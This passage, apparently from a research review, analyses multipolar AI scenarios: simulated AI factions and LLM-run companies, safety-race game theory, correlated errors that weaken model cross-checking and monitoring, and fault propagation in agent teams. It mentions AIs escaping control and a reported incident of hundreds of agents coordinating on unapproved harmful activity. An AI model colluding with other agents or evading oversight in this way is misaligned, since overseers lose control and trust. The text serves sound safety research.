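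This exercise also shows that a few factions can hold most of the power even when there are many AIs. The game world contained thousands or millions of AI factions of similar ability, but the five largest controlled about 90% of the computing power, money and access to important people. The AIs in one company's data centres, which worked from nearly the same instructions, made up a fifth of all AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one point. The public's AIs could cause trouble and raise the alarm, but they did not change the outcome much. In practice, only between one and four factions mattered. The starting distribution of computing power produced much of that result, and two sessions with different scenarios cannot show which arrangement is safer.

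Some exercises that look similar leave out the race. In the Day After AGI exercises by the think tank RAND, participants play senior American officials who must advise the president on a sudden AI crisis. The exercises test how one government might respond, but nobody plays a rival whose lead could grow. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) does include rivals. Its leading company, OpenBrain, has two competitors only a month behind, whereas OpenBrain dominated the American race in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. But it is a written story in which the group chose every event.

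### Language models running the companies

In a proof of concept from 2026, language models played the companies that built them. Claude acted for Anthropic, GPT for OpenAI, Gemini for Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's model for DeepSeek. DeepSeek operated under China, and the other three companies operated under the United States.

Each company had computing power, capital and influence, as well as four values scored from 0 to 100: how far ahead it planned, how open it was, how much risk it tolerated and how democratic it was. Each turn lasted a simulated year, and a company could take up to two of seven actions. It could buy computing power, help its country build power grids and data centres, invest, build influence, reduce a competitor's influence, lobby its government, or publish a narrative that shifted somebody's values by up to five points.

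The companies could exchange short messages, then chose their actions without seeing the others' choices. A jury of three language models, one each from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, checked every proposal against the company's resources and values. A company whose proposal failed had two more tries before it lost its turn. The program then carried out the actions, and a second jury scored the world's prosperity and the alignment of each company's conduct. A third jury adjusted the two countries' values.

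The designers report "dozens" of runs, each covering three simulated years. Claude consistently improved most from its starting position, but no company achieved a "dominant win", which the designers define as a final score at least twice the runner-up's. Runs in which the companies exchanged messages had higher prosperity scores. A scenario with a breakthrough in alignment research encouraged openness, and one in which governments took control of computing power encouraged companies to hoard resources. DeepSeek's model kept making its company more open and more democratic than its assigned values implied. The designers don't know why, but suspect that the simulation itself may encourage this.

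The absence of a dominant win is very weak evidence about whether power concentrates. Three turns is little time to double a rival's score, the rules capped the computing power of each country and of the world, and no company could disable another. The overall score also combined resources with the jury's view of a company's conduct, and the outcome depended heavily on how each was weighted. Giving resources more weight favored buying computing power and investing, while giving alignment more weight favored honest messages and restraint.

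The juries are another reason for caution, because Claude, GPT and Gemini models helped judge companies run by Claude, GPT and Gemini, while DeepSeek's model was not on the juries. The companies were also always truthful about their actions, so the apparent benefit of messages might disappear if companies could lie. "Alignment" in this simulation meant good corporate behaviour, and no AI could escape its developer's control. Even many more runs would therefore test how competition affects companies, not whether many AIs are safer than one.

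### When cutting corners pays

Evolutionary game theory reduces the race to a choice between safe and unsafe development. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of teams that race in pairs. Safe teams pay for precautions and advance at speed 1. Unsafe teams skip them and advance at a speed s greater than 1, but a team that is always unsafe has a probability p of suffering a setback and losing everything it has earned. The fastest team wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

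Teams are more likely to imitate those that earn more than they do, and occasionally one tries another strategy at random. Successful strategies therefore spread without teams having to reason about the race. The modellers then calculate which strategies the population spends most of its time using.

When the race is short and the prize is much larger than any income along the way, the result depends only on s and p. Suppose unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and a safe team earns 1 per unit of time against another safe team. Against an unsafe team, a safe team earns almost nothing. An unsafe team earns 3(1 − p) against a safe team, because it wins the whole prize and wins it sooner, and 1.5(1 − p) against another unsafe team.

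| Chance of a setback | Unsafe team against a safe one | Unsafe team against an unsafe one | What spreads | What would pay best if everyone did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.2 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.6 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 70% | 0.9 | 0.45 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.15 | Safe | Safe |

When p is 60%, being unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, yet both teams would earn more if both were safe. At 70%, a team gains nothing by being unsafe against a safe rival, but a safe team still risks earning nothing if its rival is unsafe, and that risk is enough for unsafe development to spread. In general, the whole population does best with safe development when p is above 1 − 1/s, but safe development spreads by itself only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). At this speed the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%, and Han and colleagues call the range between them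 the dilemma zone.

A rule that penalises unsafe development helps in that zone. Teams already behave safely above it, and the rule slows down development below it that would have left the teams better off on average. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory (2022)*, an overview of later work on the model, adds that regulators seldom have the data to estimate the risk of a new technology, so they may not know which zone they are in. It concludes that simply punishing every unsafe team, or rewarding every safe one, cannot fully solve the problem.

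Adding competitors enlarges the dilemma zone. The lower threshold stays the same, but the upper one rises because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. In the calculation above, the upper threshold rises from 78% with two teams to about 94% with five and about 98% with ten. Safety then hardly ever spreads without outside pressure. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that merging development teams would usually help.

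The advice changes if the race is very long. The distant prize then matters less than the income from each step, and an unsafe team that is caught loses that step's income. Safe strategies tend to win, sometimes even where the risk is so low that the teams would earn more by moving faster. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in those low-risk cases. A government that mistook a short race for a long one would therefore do the opposite of what the model implies.

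These results are limited by how welfare is measured, which is as the average income of the teams. An unsafe team that suffers a setback loses its earnings. Han and colleagues also examine setbacks that hurt the other racers, which leaves the results for short races unchanged, but they do not count harm to people outside the race. This is why a 30% chance of disaster can be acceptable in the model in exchange for being 1.5 times as fast. Almost nobody would accept that trade if the disaster were an AI that disempowered humanity.

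The model can't show whether power concentrates either, because it assumes a prize for the fastest team. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models of this kind largely assume a winner-takes-all race, whereas several AI systems might coexist. Laboratories might also share safety tests or agree to distribute exceptional profits, but it is still unclear how much such arrangements would reduce the pressure to cut corners.

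### People and language models in the same race

The model at least makes testable predictions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han had pairs of participants play a version of the race for money-like points. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step, while an unsafe move advanced them by 1.5 and earned more immediately. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points but could then lose everything. The probability of that loss was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had moved unsafely. With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who had made unsafe moves in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

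In an evolutionary model of this game at its main settings, players choose unsafe moves 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 2% of the time when it is 90%. Domingos and Han found no significant difference between real players in those two conditions, a comparison they had planned in advance. The players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe play either. The model came close to the observed behaviour only when they assumed that players imitate success very weakly and often try strategies at random.

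The rival's last move did predict unsafe play. When the players were level and the participant had last played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title implies. After two safe moves, players who were further ahead were less likely to play unsafe, but the association is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading either as cause and effect.

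In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same two-player race, each against itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe moves 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73% to 83% for three Gemini models.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to varying the number of competitors. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16% of its moves with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither shows the steady rise one would expect from Han and colleagues' model. But the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so Pham and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a test of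 group size.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues separately checked Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and older model than Claude Opus 5. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. In some versions of the task, its play depended on whether the letter P stood for the safe or unsafe move. Larger models may well do better, but the check did not cover them.

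One sentence in the instructions could affect how safely the models play more than anything in the race. When Pham and colleagues told the models that the company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very averse to them, the share of unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A simulated race can therefore turn out safe or reckless because of how its designer described the players.

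The human players' play was far more varied than that of most of the models. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns of play, and people produced all of them. About 13% of the records of play fitted no pattern, including just over half of GPT-5.4-nano's. All of Claude Opus 5's games fitted two patterns, both of which began with a safe move by each side. The model made unsafe moves nearly every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. If copies of one such model advised every laboratory in a real race, they might all recommend caution, or all misjudge the risk and recommend neglecting safety at the same time.

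## Do different AIs fail independently?

The earlier calculations for ten AIs assumed independent draws, which is doubtful if the AIs share training data or a base model.

### What a shared fault does to ten AIs

Suppose again that each of ten AIs has a 90% chance of being aligned. Half the time, the ten draws are independent. The other half, all ten share a single draw, so either all are aligned or none is.

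| Aligned AIs needed | Independent draws | One shared draw half the time | One shared draw always |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | almost 100% | 95% | 90% |
| At least six | 99.8% | 94.9% | 90% |
| All ten | 35% | 62% | 90% |

The chance of a safe outcome becomes c × p + (1 − c) × I, where c is the chance of a shared draw, p is each AI's chance of being aligned, and I is the chance of a safe outcome with independent draws. Correlation therefore moves the result towards that of a single AI. This lowers the chance of a safe outcome where an aligned majority is enough, because ten independent AIs would have been safer than one, and raises it where every AI must be aligned.

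The effect on the majority rule reverses if the AIs are probably misaligned. When p is only 10%, a shared draw half the time raises the chance of at least six aligned AIs from 0.015% to 5%, because an aligned majority is very unlikely unless all the AIs turn out alike.

Adding more AIs doesn't reduce the risk they share. If each AI has a 90% chance of being aligned and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten are misaligned is one in ten billion. If, half the time, a single draw decides the outcome for all ten, that chance rises to 5%, and it is still 5% with a million AIs.

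In this example, the correlation between any two AIs is 0.5, on a scale where 0 means their failures are unrelated and 1 means they always fail together. In most measurements of language models' mistakes, the average correlation is between about 0.25 and 0.5. Those are mistakes on test questions, though, and two models that get the same question wrong don't necessarily share a dangerous goal.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

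*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% by chance. Among 71 models on another, where each question had three wrong options, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance.

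Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This suggests that several highly capable AIs may be worse at catching each other's mistakes than one might hope. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

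The overlap may be larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Shared mistakes matter most when one AI is supposed to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims. The chance that both accept a false claim is

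p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each model accepts a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

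The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint error from 9.8% to 8.2%. If ρ stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 15% of false claims, the joint error falls to 6.8%. Choosing a more accurate checker can therefore reduce the joint error more than choosing one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

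Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of asking two models whether 61 is smaller than 72, then whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent, so the check misses the error.

*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, points out that if every agent has the same flaw, a collective failure looks exactly like successful cross-checking. It recommends that the people in charge treat unanimous agreement in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning, and add checks of a different kind, such as human review and fixed rules. The advice also applies to a single dominant AI, which would gain little from having a thousand copies of itself approve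 its plans.

### How many separate opinions does a panel contain?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much a panel of models loses through shared errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula from survey statistics, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), converts n votes with average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 (1/0.39).

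The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time. Kohli estimates that nine equally accurate but independent judges would have reached about 94%, after allowing for some questions being harder than others. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

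The best single model in Kohli's panel did about as well as the whole panel. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the best of its 15 models scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. The 98.4% figure is the relevant one if a single aligned AI could protect everybody, and the 84.3% figure is relevant if the AIs have to outvote or overpower each other.

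Panels do sometimes help. *SynthAVE* (2026) uses a panel of 21 judges, each a model paired with a prompt, to check product labels for online shops. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every individual judge. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family contributed more than adding a new prompt.

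Two populations of models can also have the same average error correlation but differ in how often every model fails at once. For example, two populations of three models might each answer four equally common types of question. In the first population, all three models fail on one type, and a different model fails alone on each of the other three. In the second, no model fails on one type, and a different pair fails on each of the other three. In both populations, every model is wrong half the time and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first population and on none in the second.

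*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and finds that real models all fail together more often than their pairwise correlations predict. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong. That is 5.2%, against a prediction of 2.3%, though with so few problems the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have helped on these problems. The equivalent in a multipolar world is a fault that leaves none of the AIs aligned.

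Choosing models that differ in the right way reduces the problem somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently two models produce their answers by compressing the answers. Two texts that share a lot of structure take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. After correction for length and the mix of characters, this measure predicted which pairs of 38 models would give the same wrong answers on unrelated tests. Differences in the answers' meaning did not predict these shared errors once the compression measure was held fixed.

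Five-model groups chosen for this kind of diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups, a far smaller gain than independence would bring. Tieman and Markou tested only questions with a definite answer and left tool-using agents for later work. They cite the 2026 Hugging Face hack as a warning about agents, in which hundreds of them coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused.

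### Monoculture without a disaster

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual happens. This differs from the usual worry about a monoculture, which is a sudden shock, like a disease that destroys a field of identical crops.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. Under fairly general conditions, at some level of algorithm accuracy, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither used it.

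In one example, two firms take turns hiring from three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0. Rankings of the candidates contain random errors of a standard kind (the Mallows model). Each firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The two hires are worth an average total of 2.48 if both firms use their own evaluators, and 2.47 if both use the algorithm. With the algorithm, the first firm to choose gains from the better ranking, but the second has to take the next name on the same list. An independent ranking would have given the second firm a fresh chance to find the best remaining candidate.

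If one firm uses the algorithm, the other gets an average of 1.24 by using it too and 1.23 by relying on its own evaluator, so neither firm gains by dropping the algorithm alone. AI developers and users could face the same incentive. Each might reasonably choose the best available base model, and together they would remove the variety that protects them all. A multipolar world that begins with many designs could therefore become a monoculture even if no one conquers the others.

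The loss in this example is under 1%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. Neither model includes failures that affect people outside the market or cannot be reversed. Kim and colleagues' simulation suggests that harm to individuals could be more serious. In a market of 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews when every firm used a randomly chosen language model. If the firms had chosen applicants independently, the figure would be about 0.3%, although some of the difference may come from weak applicants whom every firm was right to reject.

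### The case for diverse teams

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that major discoveries are more likely to come from diverse teams of AIs than from a single superintelligence. Diverse teams search more of the possible solutions and keep unpopular ideas alive for longer. For decades, for example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, partly because one influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few researchers kept working on the bacterial explanation and turned out to be right. A team can also include both cautious and speculative members, while it is hard for one investigator to be both.

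The mathematical support comes from a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". In a small example of how it works, a problem has four possible solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a solver starts at one of them at random. Solver X can reach 4 from 1 or 2 but gets stuck at 3. Solver Y can reach 4 from 3 but gets stuck at 1 and 2. Solver Z can reach 3 from 1 or 2 but can't get any further.

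X is the best individual, averaging 3.75, compared with 2.75 for Y and 3.25 for Z. Two copies of X still average 3.75, because both get stuck at the same place. But Y and Z together always reach 4, since one of them can continue wherever the other stops. Hong and Page prove that under certain conditions, a large enough group picked at random from a varied pool will almost certainly do better than a group of the best individuals.

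The theorem depends heavily on those conditions. One is that wherever the search gets stuck short of the best solution, some solver in the pool can improve on it. Another is that the pool contains many copies of each solver, so the group of "best" individuals consists of copies of a single solver. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that assumptions of this kind, such as the use of clones, have nothing to do with diversity or ability, and gives counterexamples in which the theorem fails without them. It then changes the assumptions, aiming for a fair comparison, and proves an opposite theorem in which ability trumps diversity.

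When the theorem is applied to AIs, though, the clones may be its most realistic part. Developers can run thousands of copies of their best model, and the theorem correctly implies that the copies will get stuck in the same places.

The theorem is much less useful as an argument about safety. It assumes that all the solvers want the same thing and agree on which solution is better, so they always adopt the better idea and bad ideas do no harm. The Colombian law test shows how much the second assumption matters. The 15 models scored 84.3%, but they would have scored 98.4% if they had always recognised the right answer when one of them gave it. AIs with different goals would not even agree on what counts as an improvement. Singer and Garzino Demo's argument is also about discovery, and a team that is better at discovery could be better at discovering weapons.

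### Does the danger fall exponentially?

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) make a stronger safety claim in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*. They argue that perfect alignment is impossible, so humanity should encourage competing AIs with different goals and ways of reasoning, a diversity they call agentic neurodivergence. The AIs closest to human interests could then help restrain the others.

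*Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* states that if the agents' objectives are orthogonal, meaning unrelated, the probability that all n agents adopt harmful behaviour "decreases exponentially with n". It gives no derivation. The simplest derivation assumes that each agent turns harmful with probability h, independently of the others, so all n do so with probability h^n. If h is 50%, that probability is about 0.1% for ten agents and one in a million for twenty.

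But this calculation assumes that the AIs fail independently, and AIs with unrelated goals may not. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and one whose goal is to make steel might both compete with humans for land and electricity. They could also have learned the same flaw from the same training data. Even a 1% chance that a single draw decides the outcome for all the agents keeps the probability that they all turn harmful at 0.5% or above, however many there are.

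The chance that all of them turn harmful is also the right number only if one harmless agent is enough to keep humanity safe.

The impossibility argument has limits too. It relies on Alan Turing's proof, known as the halting problem result, that no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues use this to argue that no procedure can predict for every possible AI whether its behaviour will settle down. Engineers might still be able to verify a particular AI built to be easy to check. And if AIs' behaviour can't be predicted, there is also no guarantee that their goals will remain unrelated.

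The team ran debates on ten ethical topics, such as euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth, with 1,029 comments in total. In one version, a human provocateur argued with proprietary models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. In the other, two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, played subversive agents among other open models. The open models' comments formed more than 12 clusters of meaning, while the proprietary models' never formed more than five. The open models also changed their opinions far more often, mostly under the influence of the subversive agents.

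Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this variety as resilience. The same results could show that the open models were easier to corrupt, since some of them came to accept or tolerate the subversive agents' arguments. The experiment did not test whether a varied group prevented harm that a uniform group would have allowed. The comparison is also uneven. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, the paper's 2025 preprint, acknowledges that the open models faced two subversive agents and the proprietary models only one. The published version accepts that such divergence "risks misalignment if it is not controlled".

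### When disagreement is real and when it is noise

*Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) comes closer to a controlled test of mixed models. In 120 simulated debates on child welfare or housing policy, three agents argued for different options. Seven evaluators, each with an assigned outlook such as security or simplicity, then ranked the options without seeing each other's rankings. Every agent ran on the same small model in one version, while each evaluator ran on a different model in the other.

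Evaluators that shared a model tended to favour the same option even when they were assigned different outlooks. Mixing the models reduced a measure of how concentrated their first choices were, from 70.9% to 46.1% on child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% on housing. Giving copies of one AI different roles is therefore a poor substitute for using different AIs.

Some of the additional disagreement came from models that followed their assigned outlooks poorly. Three evaluators had the same outlook, security, but ran on different models. One kept closely to that outlook, while another often argued about performance instead. Sela had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, score how well each evaluator's reasoning matched its outlook, then gave the better-matched evaluators more weight. On child welfare, this reduced the concentration of first choices from 46.1% to 40.8%. On housing, concentration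 rose from 22.9% to 26.6%, because the best-matched evaluators happened to prefer the same option. In about half of the cases where two outlooks ought to conflict, the reasoning on both sides matched the assigned outlooks.

A population of AIs could likewise look diverse because some of its members are unreliable. Their errors would be less correlated, but each AI would be worse, and Gorbett and colleagues' formula shows how easily that loss can cancel the benefit of lower correlation. Sela's models were also small enough to run on a home computer, and stronger ones might follow their roles more closely.

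If "alignment" means agreement among the AIs themselves, it can reduce diversity almost by definition. *Do AI agents trump human agency?* (Astobiza, 2025) simulated a society of agents that followed fixed rules. The agents were cooperators, defectors, free riders or "super-reciprocators", which amplify cooperation. An index of how far their behaviour converged stayed between 0.28 and 0.37 in every condition. Agents reached a consensus more easily when the population was sparse, and cooperation lasted only when resources were plentiful.

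In *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, a Springer Nature Communities post about the study, Astobiza concludes that alignment brings coherence "at the cost of diversity" and may leave less room for human judgment. The simulation is weak evidence for this. It contained no humans, its alignment index did not measure whether the agents served anyone's interests, and the index barely moved, so there was little chance to observe what would be lost with more alignment. The post also describes 157,000 agents, while the paper's abstract gives 157,097 iterations. In that abstract, Astobiza warns against mistaking the patterns such rules produce for genuine intelligence.

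### What variety costs

One large advantage of copies is that a method that aligns one should align them all. Testers can learn about the whole population from a single copy, and a repair that works on one works on the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that one method might not work on every design, which has to be weighed against the benefits of variety. Gradient Institute similarly accepts that diversity may somewhat reduce consistency and efficiency.

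The ten-AI example shows how much lower each AI's chance of being aligned can be before variety stops helping. Ten identical copies with a 90% chance of being aligned give humanity a 90% chance of a safe outcome under every rule. The table shows what chance of being aligned each of ten varied AIs needs for the group to match that 90%.

| Aligned AIs needed | If the varied AIs are fully independent | If they share one draw half the time |
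|---|---|---|
| At least one | 21% | 80% |
| At least six | 73% | 82% |
| All ten | 99% | 98% |

If varied AIs failed independently and it was enough for a majority to be aligned, developers would be better off with variety even if it lowered each AI's chance of being aligned from 90% to 73%. If the AIs' failures were as correlated as those of many current language models, that chance could fall only to 82%.

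## How do centralised and distributed agent teams cope with failure?

When agents work as a team, one agent can build on another's mistake. Researchers study this by giving the same task to teams that differ in who talks to whom and who checks the work.

### One mistake in six layouts

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, Gradient Institute, 2025) describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K. The purchasing agent trusts the figure and places rush orders for ten times too much material, and the next agents plan production and shipping around the same figure. These agents work in a chain, and the table shows what happens to the same mistake in that layout and five others.

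| Layout | How it works | What happens to the misread number |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does every step. | The agent builds the whole plan on it unless it checks its own work. |
| Independent agents | Agents work separately, and a program joins their results. | Nobody compares the results, so the number goes straight into the final plan. |
| Chain | Each agent hands its work to the next. | Every later agent builds on it. |
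| Central coordinator | One agent divides up the task, hands out the parts and checks the results. | The coordinator may notice that it doesn't fit past sales. If not, it passes the number on to the other workers. |
| Peer network | All the agents exchange messages and settle on an answer together. | Any agent may object. If none does, their agreement makes the number look confirmed. |
| Hierarchy | Managers check groups of workers and report to a manager above them. | The number has to get past every level, but the top manager may see only a summary. |

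The simplest hierarchy is a coordinator with its workers, and researchers use either term for it. They also call several kinds of team without a manager "flat", which makes results harder to compare.

### Why a coordinator both helps and endangers a team

Suppose four agents each do a different part of a job, each makes an error 10% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. The team then fails 34% of the time (1 − 0.9^4). Adding agents this way does not protect the team from errors because, as *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out, agents with different subtasks are not backups for each other.

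A coordinator that catches three quarters of the errors cuts the failure rate to about 10%. But it can also ruin the job by itself, for example by misunderstanding the task. The team's chance of failure is then

1 − (1 − c)(1 − p(1 − d))^n,

where c is the chance that the coordinator ruins the job, p is each worker's chance of an error, d is the share of errors the coordinator catches, and n is the number of workers. If c is 10%, the team fails 19% of the time. If c is above about 27%, the team would do better without a coordinator.

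This assumes the coordinator is equally likely to catch any error, but a coordinator that runs on the same model as its workers may miss the errors they tend to make.

### How far do errors grow?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google and MIT, is the largest controlled comparison. It tested five layouts, a single agent and four kinds of team, on six benchmarks: web research, financial analysis, crafting items in Minecraft, office work, fixing software and running commands in a terminal. The tests used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and covered 260 combinations of benchmark, model and layout. Every layout had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget.

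| Layout | Tasks completed | Error amplification | Contradictions | Forgotten context | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 12.3–18.7% | 15.8–25.2% | – |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 17.2 | 16.8% | 24.1% | 0% |
| Peer network | 47.7% | 7.8 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Coordinator plus peer messages | 45.2% | 5.1 | – | – | 12.4% |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 9.1% | 8.3% | 1.8% |

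The figure of 17.2 does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as one agent, because the single agent failed on 53% of tasks and no team could have failed even twice as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also shows that a team of n agents that make independent errors on separate subtasks can fail at most n times as often as one agent. The teams in the main comparison had no more than four members.

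Error amplification is an estimate, based on logs of the agents' work, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Kim and colleagues report that teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The average completion rates in the table imply a ratio of about 1.2 for teams of independent agents and 1.0 for the other teams.

Amplification also did not significantly predict performance once the analysis controlled for other measures, such as efficiency (p = 0.66). The analysis used one amplification figure per layout across all six benchmarks, so it could hardly separate the effect of amplification from the effects of other differences between the layouts.

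The independent agents also had an unusually weak design. The program that joined their results did not compare them or hold a vote, so their poor performance reflects the lack of checks more than the lack of a leader. The peer network also had no leader, but its members checked each other, and it completed slightly more tasks than the centralised team. The centralised team made fewer errors of the kinds in the table.

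The best layout depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can examine revenue, costs and the market separately, the centralised team scored 81% higher than a single agent and the peer network 75% higher. In Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the centralised team scored 50% lower than a single agent and the peer network 42% lower. One centralised team assigned separate agents to look up a recipe, check the inventory and craft the item, although only the crafting needed its own agent. Because the computing budget was fixed, every message spent coordinating the agents left less computing for the task.

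### Teams with a faulty member

Kim and colleagues studied errors that arose by themselves. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced errors deliberately, in two ways. In the first, a language model rewrote one agent's instructions so that it kept doing its job but made subtle mistakes. In the second, a program intercepted the agent's messages and by default put errors into a fifth of the lines. Only one agent was faulty at a time, and the others did not know.

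The tests covered six existing systems, two for each structure, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks were writing code, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating, and judging which of two answers was better. Errors reduced performance by an average of 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in flat teams and 5.5% in hierarchical teams. The order was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors.

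The size of the gap is less certain. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% under the two methods, and doesn't explain the difference. One of the two chains and one of the two flat systems ran only the coding task, where errors did the most damage, while both hierarchical systems ran all four tasks. This may have exaggerated hierarchy's advantage.

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' advantage to the agent at the top, which sees several answers to the same question. In one of these systems, two debaters argue about a problem and a judge decides. If one debater is faulty, the judge still has the other's answer. A tester at the end of a chain, by contrast, receives only one version of the code. The advantage may therefore come as much from having a second answer as from the judge's authority.

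Deliberate errors sometimes improved the results, by up to 12.1% in the debate system. An obvious mistake could prompt other agents to ask for a correction, which could also fix an older, unnoticed mistake. Subtle errors did more harm, and agents were easy to reassure. In one case, all six systems accepted faulty code because a comment said the bug had been fixed.

Two repairs restored most of the lost performance. The first was an instruction to every agent to challenge the work it received, and the second was an added inspector that read and corrected all messages. In a three-agent coding chain, a faulty coder cut the success rate from 76.2% to 43.3%, and the two repairs together raised it to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss. Even the most fragile structure can therefore become robust without a new layout. But a fault in the inspector would be very dangerous, because the inspector can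 rewrite every message.

### When the coordinator fails

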